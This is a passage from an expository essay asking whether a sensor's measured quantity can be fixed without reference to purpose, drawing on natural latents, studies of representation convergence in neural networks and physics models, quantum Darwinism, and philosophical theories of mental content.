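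This criterion doesn't depend on anyone's purpose, since heat moves through a room in the same way whatever the householder wants. But Wentworth's critics thought it was reasonable to use a centre of mass. They also doubted that he could make "local" precise, because many changes of variable that each mix only a few neighbouring patches can together mix all the patches. The centre of mass is also sometimes more useful in physics. For example, the pull of the Earth and Moon on a distant planet depends much more on their common centre of mass than on where either of them is.

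Locality also leaves the observer to choose the size of the patches. For a gas in equilibrium, this choice hardly matters. A single molecule's energy reveals little about the temperature, but a cube of air a thousandth of a millimetre across gives it to within about 0.05 °C, and an observer using cubes a million times wider would find the same latent. The choice matters more for 1,000 rolls of a biased die. Wentworth and Lorell recommend using the first 500 rolls and the last 500 as the two observables, because the error their theorem allows grows with the number of observables.

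### How far away, and for how long

A gear's rotation is relevant to someone standing a few feet away, but noise drowns it out before it reaches another galaxy. Similarly, no information about the gear's speed will survive until the heat death of the universe. Jenner and colleagues use this example to criticise results such as the telephone theorem, which describe what survives at infinite distance. Most useful concepts are about things much closer. Jenner and colleagues also ask whether the world has clearly separate scales or whether one level of description blends gradually into the next.

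Wentworth accepted the criticism. Natural latents avoid the infinite limit, and Wentworth and Lorell say that handling approximation was a major piece missing from the earlier theory. An observer can now look for a natural latent over two patches of air ten centimetres apart, but still has to choose that distance.

Sometimes that choice makes little difference. Wentworth and Lorell's paper considers a process that, after some number of steps, has almost certainly preserved one part of its state and thoroughly scrambled the rest. The preserved part is then approximately a natural latent between the earlier and later states. In a closed room, eddies in the air die out within minutes, while the temperature changes slowly. An observer who compares the air now with the air ten minutes from now will find the same latent, the temperature, as one who compares it with the air twenty minutes from now.

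However, there may be no sharp point at which this stops working. Suppose the temperature drifts so that its correlation with its starting value falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, every five hours. If the values follow a bell curve, the starting temperature shares 2 bits of information with the temperature ten minutes later, 1.2 bits with the temperature after half an hour, and only 0.00005 bits with the temperature a day later. The shared information fades smoothly, so an observer has to decide how much is enough.

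The observer also has to choose a tolerance for error, because requiring zero error would leave almost nothing. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) gives the example of a random bit and a copy of it that has a 1 per cent chance of being replaced by a fresh random bit. The two still share 0.955 bits of information, but the shared information that can be recovered exactly from either one drops from 1 bit to zero.

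*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates the smallest possible errors when two observers have correlated, normally distributed views of the same thing, such as two camera feeds from one room. It uses the looser, stochastic form of redundancy. If the correlation is 0.9, the views share 1.2 bits, and the larger of the mediation and redundancy errors is at least 0.18 bits. If the correlation is 0.99, they share 2.8 bits and the minimum is 0.21 bits. Someone who accepts errors of up to a tenth of the shared information would find a natural latent in the second pair of views but not in the first.

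The choice of tolerance could easily make the definition depend on purpose again, because engineers usually set tolerances according to what a part is for. Fixing one standard fraction for all sensors would prevent this.

### Whose probabilities

The agreement theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observables. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell show that its conclusion can fail badly when the probabilities differ.

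A communication line carries a string of a million random bits, and the strings at its two ends are the observables. They are identical if the line works and independent if it is broken. Alice assigns a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵, to the line being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

Under Alice's probabilities, the string at the near end is a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and the string at the far end determines it to within an average uncertainty of about a billionth of a bit. Under Bob's probabilities, a constant is a natural latent, with a mediation error of about a billionth of a bit. Each latent is almost perfect for its observer, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

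Alice and Bob nearly agree only when measured by relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is the average evidence, in bits, that the data would provide for one model over another if the first were true. Here it is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with a million. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that a small relative entropy guarantees similar natural latents, but this example rules out any such theorem.

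In the everyday sense, Alice and Bob disagree completely, since she expects the strings to match and he doesn't. Several people made this point in the discussion of the post, and one added that a short piece of evidence should be able to change people's concepts, as when a single clever experiment shows which of two theories of the brain is right. Alice and Bob could also resolve their disagreement easily by comparing the first 60 bits at each end. If all of them matched, Bob's odds would go from one in 2⁵⁰ to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a working line. So the example is a serious obstacle to a general theorem, but less of a problem for observers who can check their predictions.

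The post suggests three possible solutions: use a different measure of closeness, require natural latents to survive small updates, or define everything in terms of a single true distribution. A later addition makes some progress with a particular latent, a copy of the system made by redrawing each observable at random from its distribution given the others. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* proposes such latents because their errors should be within a fixed bound of the best available. Alice's copy usually repeats the string and Bob's usually contains noise, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the copy would reveal about the strings. The general version of this result, which the post calls mediocre, has an error that grows with the number of observables.

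*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* offers another partial repair. If a latent stays natural whatever the weights in a mixture of distributions, it is natural for each distribution separately. For the communication line, one such latent has the string as its value if the line works and the word "broken" if it doesn't. Given the latent, the strings at the two ends are independent, and either string alone leaves at most 1 bit of uncertainty about the latent, whatever the probability that the line works. Alice and Bob could both use this latent and would disagree only about how often its value is "broken".

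Nobody has shown that such a robust latent exists in general. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls tiny mixtures "the main remaining loophole".

With a thermometer, ordinary differences in knowledge are more likely to cause trouble. If someone is already certain that the room is at 21 °C, the patches of air have no shared uncertainty about temperature for that person, so temperature isn't part of their natural latent. It would be odd to conclude that the thermometer measures nothing for them. Observers could instead agree on a reference distribution, such as the conditions in the room over a year. They would then have to choose the year, much as Stich's biologist has to choose the size of the butterflies' habitat. They could choose this range of conditions without mentioning a goal.

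### Programs instead of probabilities

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. Each observable is a string of bits. A latent mediates if the shortest program that generates all the strings consists of the latent and a separate piece of code for each string. It is redundant if each string, taken alone, also has a shortest program made up of the latent and some further code. If two latents each meet both conditions, at least approximately, a short program can convert either one into the other.

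The post applies this to a customer who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks the bartender for one of those. The customer might be sorting drinks by colour and the bartender by alcohol content. But if the drinks can be sorted so that each kind has its own natural latent and different kinds have nothing in common, there is only one such sorting, and two people who look for it will find the same kinds. The observer then doesn't choose how to sort the drinks. However, the post assumes that both people already divide the scene into the same individual drinks, which it calls "our most egregious simplification".

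The choice of probabilities has now become a choice of programming language, which matters because a program that is short in one language may be longer in another. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) discusses this problem for Solomonoff prediction, a method based on program length. The method's predictions depend on which universal computer one chooses, and no computer can carry it out exactly. A standard response to the dependence on the choice of computer is that the predictions converge as data accumulate. For natural latents, switching computers adds at most the length of a program that simulates one computer on the other. That length is negligible for a large set of camera images but could matter for a handful of temperature readings.

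### In principle or in practice

A one-way permutation is a function f that shuffles the possible values of a variable so that calculating f(X) from X is easy, but recovering X from f(X) would take far too long. Since each output comes from exactly one input, f(X) contains all the information in X. Jenner and colleagues use this example to show that information theory doesn't capture something important about concepts.

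If one letter contains a long password P and another contains only f(P), then by the definition both P and f(P) are exact natural latents over the two letters, and they count as the same latent with different labels. But someone who has only the second letter can't find out the password. Jenner and colleagues argue that when people say different minds share a concept, they mean that translating between the minds would be reasonably easy, and none of the theorems guarantees this. Wentworth agreed and said he had begun working mainly on how minds represent abstractions.

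One could count a latent as recoverable only if an observer can calculate it within a fixed number of steps. Under this rule, the latent in the example is f(P), which anyone can calculate from the first letter and read off the second. The limit on steps is another choice, though it concerns what observers can do rather than what they want. A faster computer might make new latents recoverable. A version of information theory that accounts for such limits already exists, but Jenner and colleagues expect that extending the results to it could require significant work.

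The problem barely affects simple instruments. If a thermometer has 500 possible readings and outputs f of the reading, an observer can apply f to all 500 and see which one matches the output. The problem is much more serious for a camera or for the internal signals of a neural network, which have too many states for anyone to list.

### Two engineers and one thermometer

Suppose the air in a heated room settles into a lower and an upper layer, each with a uniform temperature. Both temperatures follow a common level that varies over the winter with a standard deviation of 3 °C. Each layer also departs from that level independently, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. A thermometer hangs near the ceiling.

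One engineer divides the room into a west half and an east half. Each half contains part of both layers, so either half is enough to infer both layers' temperatures almost perfectly, and the natural latent includes both temperatures. Under her division, the thermometer measures the upper layer's temperature.

Her colleague uses the two layers as his observables. The upper layer's temperature isn't part of his natural latent, because nobody can recover it from the lower layer. The layers' temperatures have a correlation of 0.9, so they share only 1.2 bits, and the closest he can get to a natural latent is a rough estimate of their common level. If he accepts that much error, the thermometer measures the common level, and its reading is wrong whenever the upper layer's temperature differs from that level.

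Now a heater near the ceiling warms the upper layer by two degrees. The first engineer says the thermometer has correctly registered the change, and the second says it now reads too high. Both divided the room into large connected pieces, so locality doesn't favour either division. Neither has asked why anyone hung the thermometer there.

They could both be right if each stated the division along with the result, just as a machinist states the temperature at which a rod has its specified length. A standards committee could also choose one division for everyone, but it would have to choose in advance. Otherwise, a developer who wanted to excuse a suspicious reading could search for a division that made it correct. Purpose can also influence which division seems sensible. A reviewer of *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* argued that real categories are partly value-laden, because people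 find it useful to define them around the features they care about. But once the observables and probabilities are fixed, the calculation gives the same result whatever anyone cares about.

Another option is to count a latent as natural only if it stays the same across many local divisions. The temperature of a well-mixed room would qualify. Neither engineer's latent in the layered room would, so the thermometer there would have no natural quantity to measure until the air was mixed.

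## Whether different observers do converge

The theorems on natural latents are conditional, so they don't show that rooms, pendulums or planets have natural latents, or that a brain or a trained network would use one if it existed. Those are empirical questions, and critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis are right that nobody has proved it.

The hypothesis combines at least four claims, and experiments could support some of them while refuting others. It implies that physical systems have low-dimensional summaries, that different learners come to use the same ones, and that people use them too. It also implies that the summaries are discrete, so that a gear's speed and its temperature count but mixtures of the two don't. A purpose-free account of thermometers depends heavily on discreteness, because without it nothing favours temperature over some mixture of temperature and humidity.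 The claim about people matters in practice because engineers need to recognise the quantity the account picks out.

### Agreement about what is similar

Most of the evidence on whether learners share summaries comes from neural networks, because researchers can inspect them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks grow and improve, they approach a common statistical model of the reality behind their data. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, its representation of that input. The numbers in two networks aren't directly comparable, so for each picture, Huh and colleagues listed the other pictures each network represented most similarly and counted how many appeared on both lists.

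They did this with 78 vision models that differed in design, training goal and data. The models that performed well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another, while the weak ones varied more. They also gave language models captions from Wikipedia and vision models the matching pictures. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbouring items matched those in the vision models.

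Huh and colleagues explain convergence mainly by arguing that the more tasks a representation has to serve, the fewer representations can serve them all. They also note that touch conveys an object's shape but not its colour, so observers with different senses may never reach identical representations. This limit applies directly to sensors. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but doubts the larger claim that they converge to a probability distribution over events in reality. It objects that such a distribution isn't itself a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is still no consensus about what the common endpoint would be.

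Some of the measured convergence was a statistical artefact. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that many similarity scores rise with a network's size even when two networks have nothing in common. Suppose that two unrelated networks describe n items with d1 and d2 independent numbers of unit variance. Each pair of numbers will show a little chance covariance, and the squares of these covariances add up to an average of

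d1 × d2/(n − 1),

which grows with the width of the networks. Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks of 24 layers offer 576 chances of a lucky one.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that one network's picture of a harbour might be paired with the other's caption for a kitchen, and repeating the comparison many times. They counted only similarity above what shuffled data would normally produce. After this correction, the convergence that earlier studies had found with global measures largely disappeared. Vision and language models still showed significant similarity in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were.

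This is less of a problem for natural latents than for the Platonic picture, because the uniqueness theorem does not guarantee agreement about distances. If one observer records temperatures in kelvin and another records the cubes of those temperatures, they have the same natural latent but disagree about which gaps are large.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues set a harder test in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They took two networks that turn text into vectors and gave each a million passages, with no passage in common. Their program learned to convert one network's vectors into the other's without seeing any matched pairs. The converted vectors had to be hard to distinguish from real ones, and converting them back had to return roughly the original. This can work only if the two sets of vectors have nearly the same shape.

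For new passages from the same source, the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the converted vector between 82 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of networks. For medical records, the success rate ranged from 1 to 100 per cent. In the worst case, the converted and correct vectors still had an average cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. A high average similarity therefore does not mean that the closest candidate is usually the correct one.

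### Whether the summaries are separate items

Two learners may have the same information but divide it up differently. Researchers who study the internals of language models often see this with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a larger network's internal activity as a sum of a few "features" from a long learned list. If the activity consisted of a discrete set of concepts, autoencoders that started from different random numbers should all find the same list.

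Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that sparse autoencoders don't converge on the same features. In autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between training runs. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the model's activity, but not a definitive list of what the model uses.

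Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2, an older and smaller model. On average, a feature from one autoencoder reappeared in about 75 per cent of the others. Many features reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to text such as word fragments and punctuation.

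However, the unstable features from one run, taken together, covered nearly the same region of the network's activity as those from another but divided it differently, so they were not just noise. The set of summaries seems to be discrete for much of GPT-2's activity but not for the rest.

### Models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Many were trained on simulated energies and forces between atoms instead of human descriptions. Some read a molecule as a string of characters, and others as the positions of its atoms in space. When given the same small molecules, these two kinds of model still matched each other more closely in which inputs they represent as similar than vision models match language models. Among the models that predict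 a material's energy, the more accurate ones had representations more similar to those of the best model.

The models' representations were also fairly simple. Edamadaka and colleagues estimated that describing them would take about 5 independent variables for a collection of small, stable molecules and about 10 for two more varied collections. For the same collection, the estimates were similar across models of quite different designs, which supports the claim that low-dimensional summaries exist.

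The training data affected the representations more than the design of the model did. For example, a model called MACE and a nearly identical model had very different representations when one was trained on small molecules and the other on materials. When the researchers tested models on structures very unlike their training data, nearly all of them produced representations that contained little information. By one global measure, the models were then more alike than they were on familiar materials. Observers can evidently agree because they are missing the same information. The mediation condition guards against this, because a summary with so little information would fail it however many observers used it.

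### Counting the variables of a pendulum

Videos of simple machines make a good test because physicists already know the right answer. A colour frame of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, but the state of a swinging pendulum can be described with two, its angle and its angular velocity. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to get a program to find such variables from video alone, using nine systems that included several pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire.

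Their first network learned to predict the next two frames from the current two, passing the information through a narrower layer. Each moment of the video gives one set of values in this layer, which can be treated as a point. The researchers estimated the dimension of the surface these points lie on from their spacing, because on a d-dimensional surface the number of points within a small distance r grows in proportion to r^d. They then trained a second network to compress the layer's values into that many variables.

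The estimates matched physics where the answer was known, with four variables for a rigid double pendulum and six for an elastic one. But the researchers had used some physics to get them, rounding each estimate to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs. Columbia Engineering (2022), in its announcement, gives the original estimate for the double pendulum as 4.7, which would normally round to five. For systems with no known answer, the program found 8 variables for the lava lamp and 24 for the fire.

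Interpreting the variables was much harder than counting them. For the double pendulum, two of the four corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but nothing matched well. According to Columbia Engineering, the program found different variables each time they restarted it, though always the same number.

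The familiar quantities were still present, but in a different form. Another small network, trained with labels for 30 per cent of the data, could estimate the single pendulum's angle from the program's variables with an error of about 6°, and the angles of the double pendulum's arms with errors of about 10°. The uniqueness theorem allows for such differences in form. Chen and colleagues suggest that one could even describe a pendulum by its kinetic and potential energy, although those two numbers don't show whether it is to the left or the right of centre.

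The experiment therefore supports the existence of low-dimensional summaries but not their discreteness. Agreement about the number of variables is also fairly weak convergence, because every smooth relabelling of the state preserves that number. The learned variables give us no reason to say that a sensor at the pivot measures the angle instead of some unnamed mixture of angle and speed.

Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether their variables were natural latents. A single frame doesn't show how fast the pendulum is moving, so velocity fails the redundancy condition if the observables are single frames, though it could pass if they were pairs of frames.

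Huang, Cho and Chen (2024) later got tidier variables in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* by requiring them to change gradually over time and to spread out over the available space. They used two variables for a mass on a spring, two for a single pendulum, four for a double pendulum and three for a fluid flowing past a cylinder, which matched earlier mathematical work on such flows. They could also find states of rest and the oscillators' natural frequencies from the learned equations. A pendulum's natural frequency is the same in any smooth set of coordinates, so observers with different variables could still agree about it.

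But smoothness doesn't single out the angle. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) also produced variables that change continuously, and it acknowledges that they don't correspond directly to the standard human quantities, because state variables aren't unique. *Physics from Video* (2026) has the same limitation in its theory, which treats the state recovered from a video as the true one up to an unknown relabelling.

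Observers may be able to separate the variables by acting on the system. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) proves that an agent with actions that each affect only one factor can recover those factors separately, each up to its own relabelling. For example, someone with a blowtorch could change a gear's temperature while hardly affecting its speed, which would rule out mixtures of the two. The list of summaries then depends on what an observer can do, as it does with a limit on computing steps.

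The proof assumes, among other things, that the observations preserve all information about the factors, but ordinary video often loses some of it. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) attributes the gap between such guarantees and real video to the difficulty of satisfying all their assumptions at once.

### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict a physical system almost perfectly without using the summary a physicist would choose. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. The network predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

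Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of their distance. Vafa and colleagues gave the trained network some examples of these forces and had it predict others. They then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, they found five different formulas, and none was Newton's. Three didn't depend on the distance. A comparison model that directly received the masses, relative positions and relative velocities gave the correct law every time.

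Vafa and colleagues saw something similar with the board game Othello. Their models proposed legal moves about 90 per cent of the time or more. When they trained a model further to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The models seemed to keep the distinctions that mattered for the next move and neglect the others. This is awkward for a purpose-free account, because what a network keeps appears to depend on its training goal, which is very much like a purpose. Defenders of convergence could reply that these networks had only one goal, and that Huh and colleagues expect agreement to come from having many.

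Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it never did so accurately. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates, added a little noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network received as input.

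When the network had access to 100 positions, Liu and colleagues could read the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the gravitational force less accurately (about 0.9). When it had access to only two, they could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) but the ellipse less accurately (about 0.9). They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions.

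This does not necessarily show that the length of the observer's memory decides which summary is natural. All the planets in this experiment orbited the same sun, so two exact successive positions are generally enough to calculate both the force and the whole ellipse. Liu and colleagues looked only for quantities that they could read off as weighted sums of the network's activity. The two networks may therefore have had much the same information in different formats. That would be compatible with the uniqueness theorem but would leave open which format a sensor should be matched to.

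Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, studied the choice of format directly. They trained 50 networks on each of four simple physical systems, including a pendulum and an orbiting planet. Each network had to learn a single function for its system and calculate the system's acceleration from it, using any combination of 172 mathematical terms. The networks gave the terms very different weights, but the main pattern in how they used them was strongly correlated across networks. Fu and colleagues concluded that two AI scientists do agree. Some of the correlation was probably unavoidable, since the terms in every network had to add up to the same acceleration.

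Physicists have two standard functions for this job: the Hamiltonian, which is usually the kinetic energy plus the potential energy, and the Lagrangian, which is usually the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. Both give the correct motion when used with their own equations. On the simplest systems, more than 90 per cent of the networks learned something like the Hamiltonian, but on harder ones they learned the Lagrangian instead. On a double pendulum, the Lagrangian fitted with an R² of 0.97 and the Hamiltonian with 0.73. Fu and colleagues attribute this partly to having supplied the data as positions and velocities. The Lagrangian uses these directly, whereas the Hamiltonian needs momentum, which can be hard to calculate. So the networks converged partly because the researchers had given them all the same coordinates.

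### Copies in the environment

Physics offers another argument for convergence, which concerns what observers can find out rather than what they learn. Wojciech Zurek's theory of quantum Darwinism starts from the fact that people rarely observe an object directly. Usually they intercept a small part of its environment, such as some of the light that has bounced off it. The environment copies some of the object's properties many times, and these are the only properties that many observers can find out independently.

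The simplest model has a quantum system with two possible states, 0 and 1, surrounded by many particles that also have two states each. The system interacts with all the particles, which leaves them in the joint state

a|0⟩|00…0⟩ + b|1⟩|11…1⟩.

Everyone who checks whether one of the particles is in state 0 or 1 gets the same answer, and so learns the same thing about the system. The phase between a and b also affects what the whole arrangement can do, but finding it requires measuring the system together with every particle. The 0-or-1 value is an exact natural latent over the particles' readings, because each reading reveals it and the readings have nothing else in common.

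Zurek and his colleague Jess Riedel calculated that in a millionth of a second, sunlight makes about 100 million copies of the information about the position of a dust grain a thousandth of a millimetre across.

In 2015, Fernando Brandão, Marco Piani and Paweł Horodecki proved a general theorem about this kind of copying. For any interaction between a finite quantum system and its environment, almost every fragment of the environment can carry information about only one measurement of the system, the same one for all of them. This holds approximately, with an error that shrinks as the number of fragments grows. The theorem assumes a division into system and fragments, and its bound is useful only if there are far more fragments than the system has distinguishable states. The shared measurement could also be completely uninformative, in which case observers would agree because none of them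 could learn anything.

Further assumptions are needed to show that many observers have good records of the result. For instance, the environment has to begin in a state that can take a clear record, and its fragments mustn't scramble one another's records afterwards. Sunlight meets these conditions well because photons hardly interact with each other. Air molecules also record where objects are, but they meet the conditions much less well because they soon collide and mix up the records.

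Quantum Darwinism therefore gives a physical reason, independent of anyone's data or wishes, why people looking at a chair from different sides agree about where it is. It explains less about how observers summarize what they see. The light in a room contains copies of the position of every scratch on the chair, and the theory doesn't require an observer to combine these positions into a single position for the whole chair.

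### Human data and human scales

A sceptic could accept most of these results and still deny that they reveal anything about nature. People took the photographs and wrote the text that most large networks learn from, so the networks may converge because they have all learned human categories. Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. Huh and colleagues found that vision models trained with captions were closer to language models than other vision models were, and that further training on image classification reduced this closeness.

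Shared data makes the claim about people especially hard to test. Huh and colleagues cite many findings that networks resemble brains in how they represent things. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives the more specific prediction that if brains share the common representation, whatever brings models closer to one another should also bring them closer to brains. But even if this held for language models, it would be hard to interpret, because the models learned from text that people wrote. The double pendulum is a more independent test, since the program had only video as input. Two of its four variables were roughly like the ones people use.

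Human text can't explain all of the convergence. Models of matter grew more alike as they improved, even though many of them had learned from simulated forces. Shared data doesn't always produce agreement either, since Vafa and colleagues' network gave five inconsistent laws of gravity after learning from a single body of data. Still, the simulations contained human choices. Physicists decided to describe matter by the positions of atoms and selected which materials to include, and the models agreed usefully only on structures like the ones they had included.

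The sceptic's point about scale is harder to answer. Chen and colleagues used an ordinary camera to film objects that people can see moving. A camera that took a billion frames a second, or one that saw only a hundredth of a millimetre of the pendulum's arm, might well yield different variables. If observers converge only when they sample the world at roughly human scales, the natural abstraction hypothesis is false as a claim about a wide variety of minds. This matters much less for sensors, because two engineers who disagree about a thermometer both work at human scales. They could state the scale along with the result, as with the division of the room.

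*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of how representations vary together can't settle what the representations are *of*, a further problem that better data might not remove. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Stich's birds are an example of it. If two networks both responded in the same way to monarchs and viceroys, they would agree perfectly, but we still couldn't tell whether they represent monarchs and sometimes mistake viceroys for them, or represent any butterfly with that pattern. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis may need to take into account the tasks a representation serves, which would reintroduce purpose.

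A more demanding test would train two learners on the same physical system, using different sensors, data from different conditions and no human labels. Researchers could then check whether each learner's variables determine the other's, and how much of the system's behaviour those variables explain. Such comparisons are only beginning. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (August 2026) said that convergence among networks that predict the effects of actions was still largely unexplored.

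## From a natural summary to the quantity a sensor tracks

Even if two learners agreed on every natural latent of a room, they would only have a list of summaries, with nothing connecting any of them to the thermometer on the wall. A purpose-free account also needs a rule that matches a sensor's reading to a quantity. We could treat the reading as one more part of the system, pick the quantity that shares the most information with the reading, or pick whatever explains why the reading agrees with those of other sensors.

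### The reading as one more observable

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss how to match a latent to a sensor, but their definition suggests a way to do it. If Λ is a natural latent of a system with observables X1 and X2, the sensor's reading R can be added as a third observable. Under this *membership rule*, which extrapolates from their theorems, R measures Λ if Λ is still a natural latent of the enlarged system. Given Λ, the reading must share no further information with the rest of the system, and the reading alone must be enough to recover Λ.

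Adding a sensor can't change the system's summary. Dropping an observable never breaks mediation or redundancy, so any natural latent of the enlarged system is also a natural latent of the original one. Because natural latents are unique, the enlarged system either has the same natural latent as the original, and the sensor passes, or has none, and the sensor fails.

Suppose a room's temperature is always a whole number of degrees from 16 to 23 °C, with all eight values equally likely, and can be determined exactly from either half of the air. If the halves have nothing else in common, the temperature is a natural latent containing 3 bits. A digital thermometer shows the right value 99 per cent of the time and otherwise shows one of the other seven at random. Someone who saw only the display would have about 0.11 bits of uncertainty about the temperature. If the display's faults are unrelated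 to anything else in the room, mediation holds exactly, and the thermometer measures the room's temperature to a good approximation.

Suppose we replace it with an on-off thermostat, a switch that closes whenever the room is below 20 °C. Each switch position leaves four equally likely temperatures, so 2 of the 3 bits remain unknown. The temperature is no longer a natural latent of the enlarged system, and nothing else can be one either, because any natural latent would have to be equivalent to the temperature. Under the membership rule, the thermostat therefore measures nothing.

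That is too harsh, because the switch does reveal whether the room is below 20 °C, and so does each half of the air. This yes-or-no fact satisfies redundancy but not mediation, because the halves also share information about how far below 20 °C the room is. The median of Carol's coin flips had the same problem. We could relax the rule so that R measures the largest function of the natural latent that someone can recover from R. The thermostat would then measure whether the room is below 20 °C.

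Ordinary thermometers need this relaxation too. Over a range of 20 degrees, two cubic centimetres of air share about 26 bits of information, but a wall thermometer readable to a tenth of a degree distinguishes only 200 values, or 7.6 bits. It fails the strict rule for the same reason as the thermostat, and only an instrument about as precise as a sample of the air would pass. Under the relaxed rule, the wall thermometer measures the temperature to roughly the nearest tenth of a degree. Because real thermometers are noisy, the recovery is approximate, and an observer again has to set a tolerance.

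Neither version of the rule depends on the numbers printed on the scale. A thermometer that always reads 2 degrees high passes as easily as a correct one, because anyone can recover the temperature by subtracting 2. To call it miscalibrated, we need a convention that "21" on the display stands for 21 °C. A purpose-free account can allow this, since the convention doesn't affect which quantity the thermometer measures. The thermostat is harder for such an account to handle. If its spring weakens and it starts to switch at 18 °C, the relaxed rule implies that it now correctly measures whether the room is below 18 °C, but most people would say that it had gone wrong.

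### The quantity that shares the most information

Many sensors respond to more than one natural quantity. A strain gauge is a strip of thin metal foil that engineers glue to a part such as a steel beam. When a load stretches the beam, the foil gets longer and thinner and its electrical resistance rises. Warming can also change the resistance. Suppose that the reading is

R = S + 0.5T + noise,

where S is the strain from the load and T is the temperature, both in convenient units and relative to their averages. S, T and the noise are independent and follow bell curves. S and T each have a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25.

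If each half of the beam reveals both its strain and its temperature, the beam's natural latent is the pair of them. A single reading can't recover both. It comes closest to recovering the mixture S + 0.5T, so under the relaxed membership rule the gauge measures that mixture, even though people use strain gauges to measure strain alone.

Philosophers of mind have faced a similar problem in deciding what a brain state represents. Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, proposed that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information, whatever caused it on a particular occasion. A fat cat may mistakenly trigger someone's concept of a dog, but the concept still represents dogs if dogs trigger it more reliably. Eliasmith (2005), in *A new perspective on representational problems*, defends a closely related proposal,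 the statistical dependence hypothesis. His earlier formulation, which Artiga and Sebastián quote in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, requires the things represented to be causes or effects of the brain state as well as statistically related to it.

Adapted to sensors, the proposal becomes an *information rule*: a reading measures the quantity with which it shares the most bits. For quantities that follow bell curves, the number of bits is

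I(R; Q) = ½ log₂(variance of R / variance of R given Q).

The reading's total variance is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. Knowing the strain reduces this to 0.5, so the mutual information between the reading and the strain is ½ log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits. The table also shows what happens if the temperature varies more.

| Candidate | Bits shared with R if T has variance 1 | Bits shared with R if T has variance 9 |
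|---|---|---|
| Strain, S | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Temperature, T | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Mixture, S + 0.5T | 1.29 | 1.90 |

The mixture scores highest in both columns because it contains everything in the reading except the noise. In the first column, even strain plus a tenth of the temperature scores higher than pure strain, sharing 0.94 bits with the reading. The information rule therefore gives a sensible answer only if something else has already excluded mixtures from the candidates.

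Even with mixtures excluded, the answer depends on the surroundings. The first column might describe a gauge in a heated laboratory, where it measures strain. The second might describe the same gauge on a bridge, where it measures temperature because the temperature varies three times as widely. The answer changes when the variance of T passes 4, even though the gauge and its wiring stay the same.

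Artiga and Sebastián make the same complaint about animals. Drone flies are harmless but look like honeybees. Suppose a bee and a drone fly are each 60 per cent likely to trigger a predator's alarm, and there are three drone flies for every two bees. Most alarms will then be false, yet the alarm seems to represent bees, since otherwise it would be hard to explain why the predator avoids the insect. Artiga and Sebastián think it absurd that someone could change what an animal's mental state represents "by simply killing some bees".

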